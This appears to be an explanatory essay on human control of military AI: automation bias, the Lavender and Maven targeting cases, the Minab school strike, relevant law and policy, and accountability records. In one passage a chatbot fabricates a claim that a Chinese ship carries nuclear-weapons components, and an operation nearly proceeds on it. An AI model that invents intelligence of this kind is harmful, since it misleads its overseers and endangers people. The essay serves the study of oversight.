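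Commanders can't detect automation bias from approval rates alone. If reviewers approve every recommendation, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be checking its output. Commanders could find out which by running exercises with planted mistakes, like those suggested earlier for air-defence crews.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of automatic approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, published accounts by six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts the central charge that personnel served as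 a "rubber stamp" although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Whether Lavender counts as AI is less important than whether analysts had other evidence and time to use it. The two accounts conflict on that point, and outsiders have no access to records that would settle it.

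If the officers' accounts are correct, the most important decision came before the individual strikes. One source told *+972* that the military approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of its results and found 90% of them accurate. If the same 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were misidentified. Whoever approved the lists would have accepted errors on that scale without knowing whom they would affect. Checking only that a target was a man could not have caught most of these errors.

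Lavender's part in causing civilian deaths is not publicly known. To establish it, investigators would need to know which strikes resulted from its lists and whether analysts would have chosen the same people without it. Rules about how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill could also have raised the death toll, even if every identification had been correct.

### One thousand targets in a day

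US forces began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets and plan operations. The Decoder describes earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

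A day has 86,400 seconds. One reviewer working without a pause would have

86,400 / 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

for each target. Twenty reviewers who divided the targets among themselves would have 1,728 seconds, or 28.8 minutes, for each. If every target needed three reviewers in turn, the same twenty people could each spend 9.6 minutes on it.

None of these figures measures the actual review time, because staff did some of the checking before the first day of bombing. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders explain that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list of fixed targets compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Staff may therefore have spent hours on some targets over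 the years but looked at them only briefly in February.

An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. Twenty people have 28,800 minutes between them in a day. If they spend 10 minutes on each of 900 familiar targets, they have 198 minutes for each of the remaining 100. This gives the unfamiliar targets more scrutiny, but buildings that have been on the list for decades are the most likely to have outdated records.

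### The school in Minab

One of the sites struck that day was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found it responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), UN-commissioned experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes.

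The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian account of Bloomberg's investigation, describes satellite images that show walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly coloured walls in 2018. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but the main American target database still listed it as a military facility.

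Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike was caused by smaller decisions that added up, rather than by a single catastrophic one. Those smaller decisions gave people several chances to notice the error.

| Chance to notice the error | What happened, according to the reporting |
|---|---|
| An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 | The analyst's tool had no link to the target database |
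| Staff reviewed the building several times | Nobody updated the database |
| Commanders could request an optional check of the intelligence | It is unclear whether they did |
| Specialists in civilian harm could have examined the site | Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked |
| Staff processed the site in Maven | Some expected Maven to flag old or conflicting data, and it is unclear why |
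| Someone approved the strike | It is not public who did, or what that person saw |

The figures for the civilian-harm team come from Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of the same Bloomberg investigation. The table therefore relies largely on one news organisation's sources, and the full Pentagon report could change parts of it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections.

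On this account, the analyst in 2019 had the relevant information and plenty of time but no authority over a strike that nobody had yet planned. The approver had the authority but was probably working from a record that listed the school as a military site. Even if a crew could have diverted the missiles in flight, they would have needed a reason to. There would have been an effective decision point if the 2019 note had reached someone who could remove the building from the list.

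It is still unclear whether AI helped cause the strike. People familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame. They said AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, while this compound would have come from the long-standing list. Software that compared old and new images, or even a simple internet search, might have revealed the school. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September named overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

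Later accounts differ on what Maven did with the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended it. The Slovenian account says that the site went into Maven with many other potential targets, and that Bloomberg did not find that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also concludes that the available reporting does not establish that AI made the decision independently. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data users enter or for finding flaws in it.

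Without Maven, the building would still have been on the list with the wrong label, but planners might not have been able to prepare 1,000 strikes for one day, so this one might have come later or received more attention. Staff might also have looked for old data themselves if they had not expected software to detect it. AI could therefore have contributed through speed and misplaced reliance without misidentifying anything. This is plausible, but nobody has published the evidence that would confirm it, such as a log of what Maven displayed and who read it.

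The military has responded to the strike partly with more AI. Palantir has added functions that check the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies or reasons not to attack a site. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures. According to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays Bloomberg through a Russian news agency, the changes include dozens of adjustments to Maven and new public data on where civilians are. Some defence officials privately warn that the risk of another such strike is still high.

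The new public data are probably the most valuable of these changes, because an online map can reveal an error in a military record that rechecking the record would miss. The warnings may also make automation bias worse. Some staff already expected Maven to flag old data when they had no clear reason to. Now that it can, they have more reason to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound. But a school missing from both the database and the public sources would produce no warning.

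Evidence from Maven's early years does not settle whether such software makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early American use of AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased when the technology was introduced. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase, since a change in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have had the same effect.

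### The false report on a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported an incident in which people caught a chatbot's mistake in time. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts what four unnamed sources told CNN. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into the chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

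The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and nobody has publicly explained what prompted the late check. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a judgement about what China might have done. If the account is accurate, AI's causal role is clearer than in Gaza or Minab because the chatbot itself introduced the false claim, although the analyst accepted it and sent it on.

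The case supports the view that the decision lies at final approval, since officials stopped the operation at nearly the last moment. They stopped it because they asked where the report came from, which its format had concealed. A second vote on the same report, without that question, would not have helped. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

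If every AI-generated claim had carried a label and a link to the original evidence, any reader could have asked that question earlier. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports experts' warning that parts of the US government use different AI tools and have no common standard for verifying the output. Readers would also soon stop noticing the labels if most reports carried one.

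### Checkpoints at escalation thresholds

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Annett and Giordano propose a remedy called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. As described in the second part of *Losing the Loop*, it includes mandatory human approval at defined escalation thresholds, software outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. The software may work with more autonomy between the thresholds, and how much depends on the mission and its risks.

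They leave the thresholds for others to define. For the strike on the drone workshop, a commander might require a checkpoint before software moves from watching a building to nominating it as a target, whenever the estimate of civilian deaths exceeds five, and for any site within 200 metres of a school. Each checkpoint would require human judgement while the plan is still easy to change, which answers the objection that final approval comes too late.

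The Breaking Defense article describes SYNTHComm differently. It criticises designs that stop an automated process to ask for human input, because this slows the AI and gives the person only a few options. It proposes translating the commander's intent into constraints that continuously shape the software's behaviour. The two versions could be combined, with constraints for routine steps and checkpoints for serious ones, but Annett and Giordano do not explain how to divide the work between constraints and checkpoints.

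Their mathematical description borrows from signal processing. They treat the agent's behaviour as a spectrum A(f), in which low frequencies stand for lasting aims and high frequencies for rapid reactions. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each part. The natural reading is

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

where S(f) is the behaviour that results. A weight of 0.2 would reduce some kind of rapid reaction to a fifth of its strength. That might describe how sharply a drone turns, but a rule against attacking schools has to be absolute, and it is unclear what frequency such a rule would have. The article also defines S(f) as the system's actual behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in the caption to its diagram. It reports no test, so for now this is an analogy more than a design.

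Checkpoints are easier to build, but they share some weaknesses of final approval. Reviewers can accept a wrong recommendation at an early checkpoint as readily as at a late one, and each review takes time. If a review takes half an hour, twenty reviewers need 75 minutes when 50 of 1,000 targets cross the threshold for review, and ten hours when 400 do. A commander in a hurry would then be tempted to raise the threshold, and planners might learn to produce estimates just below it.

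The greatest difficulty is that a threshold works only if the danger shows up in the data. A rule that required human review before boarding a Chinese ship would have applied in the spring of 2026, since nobody doubted the ship's nationality. A rule based on expected civilian deaths could easily have missed the strike on the school in Minab, because the target database wrongly listed the school as a military site, which would have made the strike look routine.

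Random checks could find some of the errors that thresholds miss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are badly out of date, and staff compare a random 100 with fresh images and public maps. They have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Most of the bad records would still be outside the sample, so the result is useful only if the commander is willing to delay the other strikes while staff search for the rest.

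## Law, policy and responsibility when control moves

A commander who learns that some target records are badly out of date and orders the strikes without checking those records may be breaking the law. The law of war places its duties on people and states, and handing control to software does not transfer those duties to it.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three duties that matter most here. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as checking the target and choosing weapons and methods that reduce the danger to civilians. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though customary law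 imposes similar duties on states outside the treaty. The protocol's definition of "attack" includes violence in defence, so these duties also apply to the use of the guns at the airbase.

Software can do part of this work, such as counting the people in an image or estimating how far fragments will fly. Weighing civilian harm is much harder to automate, because the value of a target depends on the commander's plan and there is no common unit for lives and military advantage. Conditions can also change between shots. Wreckage from a drone hit over a field may harm nobody, but over a housing block it could kill a family. The commander can weigh the expected harm once, when switching the guns to automatic fire, if the ten minutes of firing count as one attack. If every shot is a separate attack, nobody weighs the harm from most of them individually.

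### Who has to take precautions

Article 57 of the protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. Because the duty covers both planning and deciding, neither a planner nor the commander who later approves the attack can avoid it by pointing to the other. Investigators can therefore apply the law without first settling whether the real decision was made at final approval, earlier, or across the whole chain.

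It is less clear how far down the ranks the phrase applies. Switzerland once held that it bound only officers at battalion level and above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. At the airbase, the commander who marks a sector and switches the guns to automatic fire is surely deciding upon attacks. The official who accepted the classifier's error rate months earlier probably did not plan any particular attack. Article 36 partly fills this gap by requiring states to examine whether using a new weapon would break the law.

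Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, but it does not specify who must do this. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, a handover can leave nobody with the duty. For example, a pilot whose drone has lost its link cannot stop the attack. The legality of the strike then depends mostly on what the pilot and the commander checked beforehand, and on whether it was reasonable to use a weapon there that nobody could recall.

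Even where the duty is clear, a breach can be hard to prove. People are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so investigators have to reconstruct what was on the screen and what else the person could have looked up in the time available. They also have to show what was feasible, and a crew with 25 seconds can do less than a planner with two days. Criminal cases usually also require proof of intent or knowledge. An operator who accepts a wrong label through automation bias may have been careless, but an honest mistake is generally not a war crime. In the Minab strike, the public does not know who gave approval.

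### What the US directive requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense last reissued in January 2023. It has three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.
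- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operators can step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to a human in, out of and on the loop. The match is loose, because a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if a person picked its target. Under the directive, that person may choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole model of tank. The airbase guns are therefore autonomous when they may fire at anything the software classes as an attack drone, and semi-autonomous when the operator approves each shot.

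Designers must build all these weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The US government says the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The airbase commander could therefore exercise the required judgment by choosing when and in which sector to allow automatic fire, without seeing any of the targets.

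The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that an operator "has always been in the loop" under it (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that choose their own targets, and US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

Several provisions do apply to a change of control during an operation. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or get more input from an operator. Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and the system must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. After a software change, testers have to examine any new operating state. If the change alters how the system can move between states, they may have to retest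 the whole system. These tests would not necessarily catch a confusing combination of existing settings, like the one that preceded the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, even if they also have a semi-autonomous mode. Supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or mass attacks are exempt, provided they select only objects as targets. The airbase guns would probably be exempt, though they would still need testing and the ordinary approvals. The extra review therefore does not apply to the situation in which a crew is most likely to hand over control within seconds. The directive also sets no minimum time for an operator to take over and does not require a record of who had control.

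The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that only ranks targets for a commander. These exclusions apply only to the directive, so a cyber operation that disables a hospital's power supply and kills patients can still break the law of war.

### An overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. Congress must be notified of any change within 30 days, but that does not guarantee that the public will learn of it. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide, though it may soon be replaced.

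The memorandum requires AI for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not say who must have that ability during an operation or how quickly they must be able to act. It does prohibit any company from having the power to disable, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that troops depend on. The clause that makes commanders accountable covers free speech, surveillance and privacy, not the choice of targets.

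A Senate committee has proposed more specific rules in a draft defence bill, described by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. Controllers would receive adequate monitoring data. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. A separate section would have the Pentagon study how AI affects soldiers' skills, a central concern of research on the out-of-the-loop problem. The House committee's version would let the Pentagon decide much more. Congress had not passed the final bill by 17 November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

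Written rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once in use. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but without monitoring, people may not notice that a handover has begun to go wrong.

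A Pentagon memo of 28 September, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations, but it could bring guns like those at the airbase into service sooner, with less time to study how their modes interact.

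### British and Chinese wording

The British government's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be live supervision or limits that people set before activating the weapon, so the policy allows both of the airbase's modes.

China has defined which autonomous weapons it finds unacceptable. In a 2018 position paper, it listed five characteristics of these weapons, including the complete absence of human control throughout a task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. A 2022 Chinese paper described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that always remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

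| State | Required human role | Change of control during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The weapon must stop or ask for input if it can't keep to its limits, and operators need clear ways to turn functions on and off |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement | Allows live supervision or limits set beforehand, with no specific rule for moving between them |
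| China | Human control over acceptable weapons | People must be able to suspend the weapon at any time, with no specific rule for taking over its task |

China's wording looks the strictest, since a drone that finishes its attack after losing its link cannot be suspended "at any time". But its 2018 definition was extremely narrow because a weapon had to have all five characteristics to fall under it. Adding a stop button would take almost any system outside the definition, even if the operator had no time to press it. None of the three policies covers cases where a person receives control too late to understand the situation.

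### The review conference in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a new rule. In 2019, they endorsed non-binding principles, including one that people must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

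In November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave a group of government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. According to Anews, the group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and a binding protocol is still possible. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted legally binding rules quickly, but that the United States, Israel, Russia and other arms producers opposed this.

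Neither account reports any agreed wording on human control. The experts' non-binding 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it is unclear whether that phrase will be kept. The conference has so far set a timetable and a task, and a crew that hands control to a machine has no new duty under the convention.

Supporters of existing law argue that it already prohibits indiscriminate and excessive attacks, whatever technology the attacker uses. A treaty would have to define autonomous weapons, and the definition might soon become outdated. A broad ban could also rule out systems that protect civilians, such as guns that shoot down drones over a city. The US government has argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate. Rules that the main military powers reject would do little to restrain those powers.

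The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and restrict all others. The organisation regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate such a treaty immediately. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. This shows wide concern, but supporting negotiations is a weaker commitment than accepting a particular rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) had earlier judged the American directive an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems.

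The two sides differ most on how much general duties can achieve without specific limits. One commander may believe that an hour of automatic fire over a busy area satisfies the duty to take precautions, while another would allow five minutes. Existing law leaves that judgement to each commander, and a court might examine it only after people have died. A treaty could set limits in advance on duration, area or type of target. These would be easier to check, but no single limit would suit every place. A useful rule for handovers would probably have to require each state to measure how long its operators need to intervene, and forbid it from using modes that depend on their intervention when they would have less time than that.

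### Meaningful human control in the last seconds

Many supporters of new rules want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", which requires a person to do more than formally approve an attack. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible.

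Suppose a pilot marks an armoured vehicle and loses the link 14 seconds before impact, so the drone's software takes over. Seven seconds later, the vehicle's crew climb out with their hands up. The surrender is a strong reason to stop, and a pilot who could see it might turn the drone away. The image-matching software still detects the same vehicle, so the drone continues. The strike fails the tracking condition from the moment of surrender, because nothing in the system can respond to it.

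The strike may still satisfy the tracing condition. If the pilot was well trained and knew that the drone would ignore a surrender after losing its link, the strike can be traced to a person who understood the risk. If the pilot believed that the drone would break off when the signal failed, investigators would have to look for someone else who understood the risk, perhaps a commander who approved the attack anyway.

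A late handover to a person can also fail both conditions. Suppose the airbase software cannot classify an object and passes the decision to fire to the operator with two seconds left. The operator presses "fire" because the display shows a fast object and a countdown. The operator made the final choice but had no time to find out that the object was a helicopter, so the system did not respond to the reason that mattered most. The shot also cannot be traced to any understanding on the operator's part. Someone earlier might satisfy the tracing condition, such as the designer who chose the two-second limit knowing what it would do.

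The conditions therefore explain why a human in the loop may lack meaningful control and why a narrowly limited machine may still be under meaningful human control. They are harder to use as a legal test, because every weapon responds to some reasons and misses others, and the theory sets no limit on how many it may miss. The tracing condition can also seem too easy to meet if one well-informed engineer, far from the battlefield, is enough. A military applying the conditions would have to decide in advance which reasons must be able to stop an attack and name the people who need to understand each mode.

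### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

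One of Elish's examples is the sudden handover on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea a little over four minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious errors, but she argues that blaming them hides how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of the aircraft, and then returned control at the worst moment.

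The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot director in 2003 fits the same pattern. Blaming the airbase operator because the stop button was working would fit it too. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command". That wording covers more than the operator, but the operator is listed first and is usually the easiest person to identify.

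A common reply to Elish is that the law already holds commanders and states responsible. Under command responsibility, commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Commanders can also be responsible for their own orders, such as an order to use automatic fire when they know the software often misidentifies aircraft. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court convicts an individual.

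This reply is right about commanders who ignored known dangers, but it does not fully answer Elish. Command responsibility normally depends on a crime by a subordinate, and when software makes an unforeseen mistake, there may be no such crime. The commander may also have been assured that the system was safe. A state can pay compensation without finding out which design, order or training decision caused the deaths. Military discipline can punish carelessness that falls short of a crime, but the punishment will also tend to fall on the operator unless investigators look at those earlier decisions.

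### What a handover record should contain

To assign responsibility fairly, investigators need to know who had control, when they took it, what information they had and what power they had to stop the action. A recording of the final button press shows little of this. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft comes close to providing a useful record because it would preserve target-selection data and logic. Those data would show why the software chose a target, but they might not show whether anyone could have stopped the action.

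The table shows a possible record for a shot at a friendly helicopter at the airbase. All the entries are invented.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who had control, and from when | The fire-control software, from 02:10:14; before that, the duty operator |
| Who or what started the handover | The commander, during a mass attack |
| Limits of the permission | Attack drones in the northern sector, until 02:20:14 |
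| What the software showed | At 02:17:29.2, "attack drone", 91% confidence, no friendly reply |
| What was missing | The helicopter's flight plan, which nobody had loaded |
| Who could stop the shot | The operator, with a working stop button |
| Time left to stop it | 1.8 seconds before the gun fired |
| Who knew about the change | The commander and the operator, who both confirmed it |
| Earlier decisions | Software version, its test results and the names of those who approved the classifier and its settings |

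If this record omitted how much time was left, it would suggest that the operator had a real chance to prevent the shot. But in the earlier missile example, an operator needed three seconds just to notice a warning. The missing flight plan points to another failure, and the entry for earlier decisions lets investigators check whether someone had accepted a known weakness in the classifier.

The record also needs to allow for periods when nobody can stop the agent. Once a drone has lost its link, its entry should show this and the time it began. The impact usually destroys the drone's memory, so the ground station should save the target, the limits and the last image before the link fails. Clocks have to agree closely, because an error of two seconds could reverse the recorded order of a warning and a shot. The agent must not be able to edit the record.

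Even good records have limits and risks. They can show that a warning was on the screen, but not that the operator understood it. They could also make the operator more of a moral crumple zone, taking blame for other people's decisions, if they captured every movement of the operator's hand but nothing about the commander's choice of mode. A military may also have good reasons to keep the details secret, since an enemy could learn from them how a defence switches between modes. Investigators with the necessary clearance should therefore hold a copy outside the unit, so that the people whose decisions it documents cannot change it.
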